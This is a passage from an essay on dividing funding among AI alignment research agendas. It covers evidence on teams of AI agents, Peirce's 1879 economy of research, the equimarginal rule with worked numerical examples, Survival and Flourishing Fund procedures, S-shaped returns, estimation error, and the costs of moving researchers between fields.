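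TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. This is the best evidence that a huge team can also help with original theory, although we can't tell from a single run how long 100 agents would have needed.

Searches that can be split into separate areas also suit teams. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A Chinese summary of the study, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), gives the results for one model. A coordinated team found 266 flaws with about 27 million tokens of output, while agents working independently found 21 with about 6.5 million. Most of the team's advantage came from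 searching more code, which is the kind of gain Gustafson described, where extra workers do a bigger job. Within the same core directories, both methods used about as many tokens per flaw.

Teams of AI agents did worse than single agents on work that must be done in sequence. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. On financial analysis, where one agent can read the news while another reads company filings, the best kind of team scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. A single agent crafted one object in the game by looking up the recipe and placing the materials, while a team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, and spent its effort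 on messages.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so their results show that splitting a fixed budget can hurt performance. Splitting a budget is a harsher test of teams than adding money. The models they used are now more than a year old.

Clear feedback seems to matter as much as the structure of the task. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents that shared their findings solved as many unfamiliar puzzles as a group four times its size whose agents worked alone. Four communicating agents also shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution. But independent agents could do better when computing power was limited or there was no clear measure of progress.

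Many alignment problems lack such a measure. Searching models for faults is like hunting for security flaws, and a large team of agents could probably work on it now. But an agenda that is still looking for the right way to define a model's goals has no clear outline of the problem and no way to score progress.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that more agents make work faster but help much less with harder problems. By one of Naam's figures, OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold, or about 7 percent for each doubling of tokens. Experiments also need chips and time, so these figures suggest that something other than agents was scarce. The agents may still have been useful, since the extra tokens may have made each experiment better.

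### Steady support and a surplus to spend elsewhere

Agenda A, the one with five yearly rounds, returns 100 units for $20 million, or 5 units per million dollars. Agenda B returns 2 units per million and can use up to $16 million a year. A risk-neutral funder with $20 million a year should give $4 million to A and $16 million to B every year. After five years, A will have produced 100 units and B 160.

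If the funder gives A all $20 million in the first year because A is the better agenda, A still takes five years, and $16 million sits in its bank account. B gets nothing that year and can't catch up later because it has its own yearly limit, so B ends with 128 units instead of 160. A funder who gives A $20 million every year does far worse, with 100 units in total and $80 million unspent.

Sending the surplus elsewhere is safe only if funding for A's later rounds is secure. Suppose the funder has $20 million to spend once and expects nobody else to support A. Giving $16 million to B would produce 32 units and leave A without funding after one round, while keeping the whole sum for A would produce 100. The surplus is therefore whatever remains after the funder has covered A's later rounds, either with money in hand or with income it can count on.

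For the same reason, if A misses a year's funding, it finishes a year late, and doubling its funding the next year won't make up the time. A promise of $4 million a year for five years is worth more to A than the same total in irregular grants.

A deadline can mean that a funder should start with the less productive agenda. Suppose agenda C needs one year and $4 million, and returns 40 units, or 10 units per million, which is twice A's rate. The funder has $4 million this year and $8 million a year from next year, and results are useful only if they arrive within five years. If it funds C first, A can't finish in time. If it funds A first, it can still pay for C next year and get 140 units from the two together.

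A shorter deadline has the opposite effect. If results have to arrive within four years, A is worth nothing and the funder should choose C and B.

Nobody knows the date, so the funder has to estimate the chance, p, that at least five years remain. If the funder has to commit all $20 million at the start, A returns an expected 5p units per million dollars and beats B only if p is above 40 percent. If each year of delay would lower A's chance of finishing in time by 5 percentage points, starting a year late loses an expected 5 units, as much as $2.5 million would produce in B. The case for A is stronger if its early rounds are useful even when the last one comes too late.

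## The rule of equal marginal value

When returns diminish within every research agenda, a funder can use the equimarginal rule to decide how much to give each one. Under this rule, the funder divides the budget so that the last dollar adds the same value in every funded agenda and would add no more in an unfunded one.

### Peirce's economy of research

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce applied this rule to research in 1879, in a short paper for the United States Coast Survey, *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*. Economists had begun using marginal analysis less than ten years earlier, according to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)*. Hardly anyone noticed the paper for almost a century, until it was rediscovered by Nicholas Rescher, who proposed the law of logarithmic returns. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) thinks there is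 a case for calling Peirce's paper the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

Peirce imagined several investigations, each trying to measure something. The probable error of a measurement, r, is the margin that half of all errors stay within, and its inverse, s = 1/r, is the precision. The model needs a cost and a benefit for each improvement in precision:

- Averaging four times as many independent observations halves the error, so total cost rises with the square of s. A small increase ds therefore costs ks · ds, where k depends on how expensive the observations are.
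- Errors are costly because people do extra work to allow for them, as when an engineer builds a bridge stronger than necessary. Peirce took this wasted effort to be proportional to √(a + r²), where a represents uncertainty from other sources. A small reduction dr in the error then saves hr/√(a + r²) · dr, where h depends on how expensive the effort is.

A story in Peirce's *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude* shows why the rule matters. A surveyor named Phoenix wanted the distance from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. He measured one part of the route very precisely, at great expense, and relied on a driver's guess for the other. If the guess has an error of 100 metres and the measured part an error of 1 metre, eliminating the smaller error reduces the total error by half a centimetre.

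Peirce called the ratio of benefit to cost the "economic urgency" of an investigation. We would call it the marginal value of money. Reducing the error by dr raises precision by dr/r², which costs k · dr/r³, so the urgency is

(h/k) · r⁴/√(a + r²).

The urgency is proportional to r³ when a is small and to r⁴ when a is large. Halving the error r cuts the urgency to between an eighth and a sixteenth, while halving h only halves it. Peirce concluded that our ignorance of a question matters between three and four times as much as the value of the answer or the cost of the work.

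In Peirce's model, quadrupling total spending on an investigation halves its error and cuts its marginal value to between an eighth and a sixteenth of its earlier level. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value would fall only to a quarter, so returns diminish faster in Peirce's model.

*§23. Economy of Research* (2004) gives Peirce's later description of the resulting procedure in words. A researcher starts with the most rewarding study and continues until it is no more rewarding than beginning another. The researcher then carries on both, at rates that keep them equally rewarding, until a third is worth starting.

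The 1879 paper includes the practical case of a reversible pendulum, which can swing from either end. Peirce wanted to know how long to swing it with the heavy end up and how long with the heavy end down. The final calculation multiplies each period of swing by the distance from the support to the pendulum's centre of mass, so errors matter more in the position where that distance is longer. Without certain disturbances, the best times are proportional to the distances. If the distance is three times as long with the heavy end down, that position should get three quarters of the time.

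Most alignment research doesn't consist of repeating a measurement, so Peirce's formulas for cost and benefit don't carry over, but the rule doesn't depend on them. Peirce warned, however, that the theory assumes people are trying to find the truth, and that the economics are entirely different for those who want personal distinction.

### Two ways to derive the rule

The simplest way to derive the rule is to consider moving money between two agendas. Suppose another $1 million would add 3 units of value in agenda A, and taking $1 million from agenda B would lose 2. Moving the money gains 1 unit. As the funder moves more money, A's marginal value falls and B's rises, so each transfer gains less than the last. The gains stop when the two marginal values are equal or when B has no money left. In the second case B should get nothing, even though its first dollar would do some good.

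The same result follows from calculus. The funder has a budget C to divide among n agendas, where agenda i gets xᵢ and produces Vᵢ(xᵢ). To find the best division, we subtract a charge of λ for each dollar spent and maximise

V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) − λ(x₁ + … + xₙ − C).

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. We choose it so that spending comes to exactly C. No agenda can receive less than zero, so the conditions for the best division are

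- Vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every agenda that gets money
- Vᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every agenda that gets none.

The second condition covers agendas whose first dollar is worth no more than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

These conditions guarantee the best division if returns diminish everywhere. A curve that bends downward never rises above its tangent, so changing an agenda's funding from xᵢ to yᵢ can't add more than λ(yᵢ − xᵢ) to its value. The changes in funding add up to zero because the budget is fixed, so no other division can have a higher total value. The argument fails if a curve bends upward anywhere, as an S-shaped one does at first.

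The multiplier is also the value of one more dollar in the funder's budget. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, explains that Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness threshold in global health and wellbeing is an estimate of this value. Staff convert gains in health and income into a common unit, and they lower the threshold, which they call the bar, if they repeatedly can't find enough grants above it.

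Oehlsen illustrates the rule by comparing malaria prevention in sub-Saharan Africa with childhood cancer treatment in the United States. Seasonal malaria medicine costs about $5 to $6.50 per child per year, so a grantmaker who wants to save children's lives should fund malaria prevention first and continue until the next dollar would save as many lives in cancer treatment. No existing philanthropic organisation is rich enough to reach that point, so such a funder would give nothing to cancer treatment, although it is a good cause.

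Alignment research has no such unit, but a funder can apply the rule using only relative judgements, for example that the next million would do twice as much good in A as in B.

### Dividing $60 million among three agendas

Suppose three agendas have returns curves of the form

V = w ln(1 + x/10),

where x is in millions of dollars. This is the repaired version of the logarithm, with a finite slope at zero. The weight w is 6 for agenda A, 3 for B and 1 for C. An agenda's marginal value is w/(10 + x), so the first million is worth about 0.6 units in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C.

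The funder starts with A. After $10 million, A's marginal value has fallen to 6/20 = 0.3, the same as B's first dollar, so B starts to receive money too. From then on the funder keeps the two marginal values equal:

6/(10 + x_A) = 3/(10 + x_B) = λ.

This gives x_A = 6/λ − 10 and x_B = 3/λ − 10. The two must add up to the budget of $60 million, so 9/λ − 20 = 60 and λ = 9/80, or 0.1125. A gets $43.3 million and B gets $16.7 million. C gets nothing, because its first dollar would be worth 0.1, which is less than λ.

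C has to wait until λ falls to 0.1, which happens when the budget reaches 9/0.1 − 20 = $70 million.

| Budget ($M) | A | B | C | Value of the next $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 23.3 | 6.7 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 43.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 68 | 29 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 128 | 59 | 13 | 0.04 |

The number of agendas worth funding therefore depends on the size of the budget. A funder with $10 million may support only A while a funder with $200 million supports all three, even if they agree completely about the agendas.

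Spreading money too widely can be worse than not spreading it at all. The best division of $60 million is worth 12.99 units. Giving everything to A is worth 11.68, but an equal split is worth only 10.99, because a third of the money goes to an agenda that shouldn't get any. The best division of $44 million would do as much good as the equal split of $60 million.

### Chances of success and the shape of the curve

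If an agenda might turn out to be worthless however much funding it receives, the funder multiplies its weight by its chance of success. A's weight of 6 could mean a 60 percent chance of a success worth 10 or a 10 percent chance of one worth 60, and a risk-neutral funder treats the two the same.

Suppose bad news halves A's chance of success, so its weight falls from 6 to 3. With a $60 million budget, A and B now get $28.6 million each, and C gets $2.9 million. The news was only about A, but it makes C worth funding because the last dollar spent on A or B is now worth less.

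The funder has to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. If the returns curve already describes how the chance of success grows with spending, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem, the weight should reflect only the remaining uncertainty, which might include doubts about whether a solution would be useful.

With purely logarithmic returns, V = w ln x, the ratio w/x must be the same for every agenda, so funding is proportional to the weights, as in the earlier comparison with the Kelly criterion. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent for any budget. The repaired curve gives nearly the same shares when the budget is very large.

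The shares depend heavily on how fast returns fall. Suppose marginal value is w/x^η, where a larger η means a faster fall. Each agenda's share is then proportional to w^(1/η). The table applies curves mentioned so far to the same weights of 6, 3 and 1.

| Returns curve | η | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 curve for GiveWell | 0.375 | 86% | 14% | 1% |
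| Square root | 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Peirce, little other uncertainty | 1.5 | 52% | 33% | 16% |
| Peirce, much other uncertainty | 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Two funders can therefore agree that A is twice as promising as B and still disagree about whether A should get six times as much money or only 1.4 times as much. To justify an allocation, funders need to say how fast they think returns fall, as well as which agendas they prefer.

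### What wrong weights cost

Nobody knows the weights exactly, so it helps to know how much a mistake costs. Assume purely logarithmic returns and true weights w that add up to 1, and suppose the funder divides the budget in shares v instead. The value lost is

D = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ).

Multiplying the whole budget by m changes total value by ln m, so a mistake that lowers total value by D is as bad as losing a fraction 1 − e^(−D) of the budget and dividing the rest perfectly. With true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, some possible mistakes are equivalent to losing the following fractions of the budget.

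| Shares for A, B and C | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|
| 55%, 32.5%, 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 50%, 35%, 15% | 2% |
| 66%, 33%, 1% | 13% |
| Equal thirds | 18% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 19% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 59% |

Small mistakes in dividing the money reduce total value only slightly, because marginal values are equal at the best division and moving a little money from one agenda to another gains about as much as it loses. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error. The second row has twice the error of the first and nearly four times the loss.

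A funder with $100 million who splits it equally among these agendas does as much good as a perfectly informed funder with $82 million. Perfect knowledge of the weights is therefore worth at most $18 million to the first funder. Spending something on evaluating agendas makes sense, but there is little reason to argue about whether A should get 55 or 60 percent.

The third row depends heavily on the pure logarithm's infinite slope at zero. In the $60 million example, where the starting slopes were finite, it was correct to give C nothing. Misjudging how useful the first few million would be can therefore matter more than misjudging the weights.

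### Several funders

An agenda's marginal value depends on all the money it has, whoever gave it. Davis, in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, lists this among the main difficulties in comparing charities. If other funders have given agenda i the amount oᵢ, a new funder should choose its own gifts gᵢ so that

Vᵢ′(oᵢ + gᵢ) = λ

for every agenda it supports. The rule applies to the field's total, and a single funder's grants may look nothing like the best overall division.

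Suppose other funders have given $50 million to A and nothing to B or C, and a new funder has $10 million. A's marginal value has fallen to 0.1, while B's is 0.3 and would still be 0.15 after another $10 million. The new funder should give everything to B, which adds 2.08 units. If it ignored the other funders' grants and split its $10 million in the proportions ideal for a total of $60 million, it would give $7.2 million to A and $2.8 million to B, and add only 1.42 units.

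A small donor may still be right to give to a single agenda, for Landsburg's reasons. If the field is already well balanced, it hardly matters which of the funded agendas the donor picks. With $60 million divided correctly, another $100,000 adds about 0.011 units whether it goes to A or B.

Small donors, however, seldom know what everyone else is giving. A pooled fund can find out for them. Longview runs one that raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, about $690 each. Its grantmakers follow other funders' plans so they can fill gaps.

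Large funders can also coordinate by deciding on grants one after the other. In its second grant round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) shared many applicants with another programme, Lightspeed Grants, and the investor Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Lightspeed settled its grants first, and the fund then took those amounts into account to avoid giving any applicant too much.

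In 2025 the fund also told other donors where it would have put more money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates grants from an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and another $990,000 of the next $10 million. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence would have received $360,000 and then only $150,000 more. Part of the difference may be due to how the simulation divided the extra money among evaluators, but the results show that the best funding gap to fill can depend on how much a donor has.

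The fund also offered about $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which pay out only if other people donate too. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), applicants who accepted such a pledge got a higher score because the algorithm counted the effect of the outside money. That is reasonable if the money is new to the field, but if donors move it from a similar organisation, the field's total is unchanged and the match achieves much less than it appears to.

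Gap-filling is harder when funders disagree. Suppose one funder thinks B should have $10 million in total, while another thinks it should have $20 million and will make up any shortfall. If the first funder gives B $5 million, the second gives B $5 million less and spends that money on something else. In effect, the first funder has paid for the second funder's next choice. The first funder may therefore prefer to support an agenda that it thinks the second undervalues.

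Funders' budgets may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value, since several of the largest donors probably have much of their wealth tied to AI. In the three-agenda example, if the field's total fell from $60 million to $30 million, the best amount would drop by 46 percent for A and 60 percent for B. In that case, a funder who still had money should not automatically replace whatever others had withdrawn from B.

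### Choosing the next grant

A funder can apply the rule by giving each grant to the agenda where it would add the most, then updating its estimates before making the next one. This only requires estimating what one more grant would achieve in each agenda, which is easier than estimating the whole returns curve.

The table applies this to the three earlier agendas, with six $10 million grants. The columns show what the next grant would add in each agenda.

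| Grant | A | B | C | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.16 | 2.08 | 0.69 | A |
| Second | 2.43 | 2.08 | 0.69 | A |
| Third | 1.73 | 2.08 | 0.69 | B |
| Fourth | 1.73 | 1.22 | 0.69 | A |
| Fifth | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.69 | A |
| Sixth | 1.09 | 1.22 | 0.69 | B |

A ends with $40 million and B with $20 million, for a total of 12.95 units. The best possible division would produce 12.99, so the funder loses almost nothing by working in large steps. But it has to judge each grant as a whole, because the first dollar of a $10 million grant can be worth much more than the last.

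Peirce gave similar advice to anyone with a new research fund. Existing lines of work should continue while their trained people and equipment last, because much of their cost has already been paid. But most of the new money should go to new fields, which will probably be more profitable and will stay profitable for longer.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund automates the procedure. Its evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how the marginal value of money to each applicant falls as the grant grows. An algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, each time giving a little money to the applicant with the highest marginal value by that recommender's estimates. In one early funding round, each turn was worth $1,000.

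By default in that round, marginal value fell in a straight line from the first dollar to zero at the last dollar the applicant could use. This rewarded large requests. Under this default, an applicant whose first dollar is worth twice the bar gets half of what it can use, so convincing a recommender that it can use $2 million instead of $1 million raises its grant from $500,000 to $1 million. Funders who rely on applicants to tell them how much more money they can use should expect them to exaggerate.

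The recommenders can also disagree widely. In 2025 the fund's algorithm recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Three recommenders in one group accounted for $1.56 million of this, and a separate group of six accounted for $46,000. A simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's estimates gave the institute nothing. The fund deliberately favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about. Its procedure therefore equalises marginal values as each recommender sees them, and one recommender may think the last dollar of another's share is poorly spent.

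## When the rule gives the wrong answer

The equimarginal rule is certain to find the best division of a budget only under five conditions:

- Returns diminish from the first dollar in every agenda.
- The funder can divide money into amounts of any size.
- Progress in one agenda doesn't change the value of progress in another.
- The funder knows each agenda's marginal value.
- Money and people can move between agendas at no cost.

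Agendas that affect each other's value need a different calculation. Each of the other four conditions can fail even when agendas are independent.

### Agendas that start slowly

Suppose two identical agendas, A and B, have S-shaped returns curves. With x million dollars, each produces

V(x) = x²/(x² + 100).

An agenda can produce at most 1 unit, and it produces half of that with $10 million. If the agenda has x million dollars, the marginal value of funding is 200x/(x² + 100)², which is zero at the start, rises until the agenda has about $5.8 million, and then falls.

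| Budget | Division between A and B | Marginal values | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | 5 and 5 | 0.064 and 0.064 | 0.4 |
| $10M | 10 and 0 | 0.05 and 0 | 0.5 |
| $20M | 10 and 10 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 1.0 |
| $20M | 20 and 0 | 0.016 and 0 | 0.8 |

With $10 million, the equal split equalises marginal values but is the worst possible division. Moving a dollar from B to A raises A's marginal value and lowers B's, so moving the next dollar gains more, whereas with diminishing returns it would gain less.

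All four rows satisfy the rule, because the first dollar given to an unfunded agenda is also worth nothing. A funder who checks only marginal values therefore can't tell good divisions from bad ones, and has to compare total value instead. The total is higher with a single agenda for budgets below about $14.1 million and with an equal split for budgets above that.

This becomes difficult with many agendas. *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) proves that problems of this kind are NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the exact answer. The paper also describes a good approximation, which replaces the slow early part of each curve with a straight line from the curve's start to the point where the line just touches the curve from above. Returns on the altered curve never increase, so the usual rule works again.

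In this example the line touches the curve at $10 million, where average value peaks at 0.05 units per million. The agenda should usually get either nothing or at least $10 million. Udell and Boyd found the same pattern in a simulated auction, where the best strategy was generally to bid past the steep part of the curve or to give up on the item.

The error from this method depends on the number of constraints, such as budgets, and doesn't grow with the number of agendas. Suppose a funder has $105 million and twenty agendas like A. Giving $10.5 million to each of ten agendas produces 5.24 units, and the upper limit from the straight lines is 5.25 for any division. So slow starts are a reason for a small funder to support fewer agendas, but a large funder should still support many.

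### Fixed costs, team size and shared tools

80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that small organisations often have increasing returns, because as they grow, staff can specialise and fixed costs such as legal registration take up a smaller share of the budget. Its example is Giving What We Can, which had five staff and about 1,000 members who had pledged to donate. Membership roughly doubled in 2014, while the cost per new member was falling.

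Growing fame could also have lowered that cost, and recruiting members is quite different from research. Still, 80,000 Hours makes the useful point that funders who assume returns fall after the first few hires will start too many new organisations and neglect small ones that are no longer new.

Some evidence suggests that research groups need a minimum size. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, compared the size of British university research groups with their ratings in a 2008 government assessment. In most subjects, quality per person rose with size up to a breakpoint, then rose more slowly or levelled off. Below the breakpoint, each new member therefore added more to the group's total than the one before. Kenna and Berche attribute this to conversations between colleagues.

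Kenna and Berche define critical mass as half the breakpoint. A new member adds more to a group between critical mass and the breakpoint than to a large group. They estimate critical mass at about 6 people in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and no more than 2 in pure mathematics. For computer science they found three possible values, 6, 16 and 25, perhaps because the field combines several kinds of work. They recommend moving staff from large groups to medium-sized ones, but only after a small group has reached critical mass.

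Good groups also attract more staff, though Kenna and Berche argue that this isn't the main reason for the pattern. A follow-up, *Academic research groups* (2015), acknowledges that several citation analyses found no evidence of a critical mass. A funder shouldn't apply these numbers to alignment, but it can ask each applicant what the smallest useful team would be and why.

Returns can also rise because early work makes later work easier. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) illustrates this with the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of more than 150,000 protein structures. Proteins with similar sequences tend to have similar shapes, so each structure helps researchers predict others.

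In Carnehl and Schneider's model, a discovery far from existing knowledge has little immediate value because it doesn't help much with the questions in between. But later researchers can work on those questions from both sides, so a patient funder should sometimes support such research, provided it is neither very cheap nor very expensive. They also find that the funder has to reward success as well as pay the costs, since researchers would otherwise still prefer questions with a better immediate payoff.

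### Giving a young agenda a proper trial

A funder who gives each small grant to the agenda where it would add the most may never start an agenda whose returns follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose agenda A has such a curve, and agenda C reliably produces 0.03 units per million dollars. The first million in A would produce only 0.01 units, so C gets that grant and every later one. Yet $10 million would produce 0.5 units in A and only 0.3 in C.

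*Concave and convex altruism* suggests comparing whole projects instead. The funder estimates the value of each project's realistic best case, the cost of a good attempt at achieving it, and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying the value by the chance and dividing by the cost gives the project's average return. The funder pays in full for the project with the highest average return that fits the budget, then repeats the process with the remaining money. This works best when the budget is much larger than the cost of a typical project.

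A young agenda may also need substantial funding before anyone can judge it. Suppose agenda D has a curve of the same shape as A's but is only a fifth as productive. After $2 million each, A has produced 0.04 units and D 0.01. If evaluators' estimates are typically off by 0.1, they can't tell the two apart. After $10 million each, A has produced 0.5 and D 0.1, and the difference is obvious.

Supporters of a failing agenda can always claim that success needs a little more money. The funder should therefore ask what the early money will buy, such as software or a minimum team, and set in advance the amount it will spend before it reviews the results.

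Small funders can get an agenda past a slow start by funding it together. Five funders with $2 million each produce 0.19 units in total if they choose five different agendas like A, and 0.5 units if they all choose the same one. Each can agree to pay only if the others pay too, as donors do on some crowdfunding sites.

Another option is a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, chosen at random, decides how to spend it all. Increasing returns can give a risk-neutral funder a reason to take this financial risk. A funder with $5 million can expect 0.2 units from giving it to A, but 0.25 from an even chance of having $10 million to give.

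### Grants that come as whole packages

Some grants are useful only in full, since half the money for a training run may buy nothing. *Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019) shows that if each use of a resource yields a benefit only above a threshold, finding the best allocation is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. The planner needs to know the thresholds only well enough to choose the right set.

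Suppose a funder has $10 million and three packages to choose from.

| Package | Cost | Value | Value per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6M | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | $5M | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | $5M | 8 | 1.6 |

A has the highest value per dollar, but buying it leaves too little money for B or C. B and C together cost exactly $10 million and are worth 17 units, compared with 12 for A alone. With $11 million, the funder should buy A and B instead.

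The comparison also depends on what happens to unspent money. If the funder can keep the $4 million left after buying A and get more than 1.25 units per million from it next year, A is the better choice after all.

Indivisible grants can lead to more spreading or less, depending on which packages fit the budget. Indivisibility matters most when packages are large compared with the budget. If the funder buys packages in order of value per dollar and stops at the first that doesn't fit, the loss can't exceed the value of that package, so a foundation with $500 million to spend on $5 million packages can safely ignore the problem.

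### Mistaken estimates

Funders rarely know marginal returns and mostly see average returns. Averages overstate marginal returns when returns diminish, but can understate them if returns rise at first. On the S-shaped curve above, an agenda that has received $2 million has averaged 0.02 units per million, and one that has received $20 million has averaged 0.04. But the next million would add 0.044 units to the first agenda and only 0.015 to the second.

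A small budget isn't a reliable sign of high marginal value. *is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that diminishing returns would make it one if other funders gave their money at random, but they don't. An agenda may have little money because several competent funders judged it to be weak. If all funders followed the equimarginal rule perfectly, every funded agenda would have the same marginal value whatever its budget.

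Errors also do more harm when a funder chooses the option with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the option that appears best is likely to be one the funder has overestimated. In the paper's example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options, it would average 1.54.

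The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the value that was typical of such agendas before anyone evaluated this one. If true values have a standard deviation of σ and errors have a standard deviation of τ, and both follow a bell curve, the funder should keep a fraction

σ²/(σ² + τ²)

of the difference between the estimate and the typical value.

Suppose agendas typically yield 1 unit per million, with σ = 1. A speculative agenda is estimated at 3 units, with τ = 2, so the funder keeps a fifth of the difference from the typical yield, and the corrected estimate is 1.4. A better-understood agenda is estimated at 2.2, with τ = 0.5, so the funder keeps four fifths of the difference, and the corrected estimate is 1.96, which is higher than the speculative agenda's. A risk-neutral funder should make this correction too, because it improves the estimate of expected value.

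If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the correction pulls them toward their average without changing their order. For example, if errors are as large as the true differences between agendas, estimated weights of 5, 3 and 1 become 4, 3 and 2. With logarithmic returns, the leading agenda's share of the budget falls from 56 to 44 percent. In this case, uncertainty about marginal values is a reason to spread money more evenly. But if estimates for new agendas are much less certain than those for established ones, the correction can favour the established ones.

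### Small grants that help a funder learn

A grant can be worth making for what the funder learns from it, even if its expected output is low. Suppose a funder has $20 million this year and $20 million next year, and that returns are linear, for simplicity. Agenda A yields 2 units per million dollars. Agenda B has a 20 percent chance of yielding 5 units per million and an 80 percent chance of yielding 0.5, so its expected yield is 1.4.

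If the funder considers only this year's output, it gives all its money to A. Suppose a $2 million pilot grant would reveal which kind of agenda B is. The pilot reduces this year's expected output by 1.2 units. If B turns out to be the better kind, the funder moves next year's $20 million to B and gains 60 units. The chance of this is 20 percent, so the expected gain is 12 units, ten times the output lost to the pilot.

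This year's marginal values should therefore be unequal, at 2 units per million in A and 1.4 in B. The pilot would be a waste if the funder had no money next year and nobody else would use the result.

The pilot also has to be informative enough to change the funder's choice. B becomes the better choice only if its chance of being the better kind rises above one third. Suppose a weaker pilot would either raise that chance to 30 percent or lower it to 10 percent. The funder would choose A in both cases, so the information would have no value for this decision.

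The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that this problem is general. Their model implies that a very small amount of information has no marginal value, as Chade and Schlee explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (2000). Useful information must then have increasing returns over some range, much like an agenda with fixed costs.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that the result depends on how someone chooses the information. If they choose whatever is most useful for the decision, the first unit has value and further units never bring increasing returns. For example, a test of B might usually find little but have a 1 in 50 chance of proving that B is the better kind. Measured by the expected reduction in entropy, this test provides about as much information as the weaker pilot, but it is worth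 1.2 units because its rare positive result would change the funder's decision. Before paying for a pilot, a funder should ask which result would change its next grant and how likely that result is.

Computer scientists study such choices as bandit problems, named after a gambler who can find out which slot machine pays best only by playing them. *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Resource Allocation* (2021) considers the version in which a decision maker must divide a fixed budget among several uses with uncertain rewards. The need to learn is usually a reason to spread money more widely at first. What the funder learns may later be a reason to concentrate it, and in the example the funder gives its entire second-year budget to whichever agenda is better.

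### The cost of moving people

A funder who equalises marginal values every year may waste skills that took years to acquire. Suppose a researcher would produce 10 units a year in agenda A and 12 in agenda B, but would lose 5 units of output while learning the new work. The extra output from B would take two and a half years to make up for that loss. If B will probably stay ahead for only a year or two, the researcher should stay in A despite the difference in marginal value. If the more productive agenda changed every year and the researcher always switched to it, each move would gain 2 units and lose 5.

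*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) suggests that these costs are substantial. It examined targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that it took a great deal of money to persuade a scientist to change direction even slightly. But more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

Other research has found a "pivot penalty", meaning that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from what they did before. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data but suggests other possible explanations for the finding, including changes in what journals prefer.

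*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who change discipline are at a disadvantage as early as PhD admission, even though they have less experience to lose than established researchers. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions disadvantage. Funders who want to bring people from other fields into an agenda may therefore do well to pay for introductions and mentoring as well as salaries.

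Laboratories also lose staff when grants stop and restart. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines laboratories whose main NIH grants were renewed but whose money sometimes arrived late. In laboratories with only one such grant, a gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent. About half of these people seem to have left the country for good. Gaps of more than 90 days had no larger effect than shorter ones.

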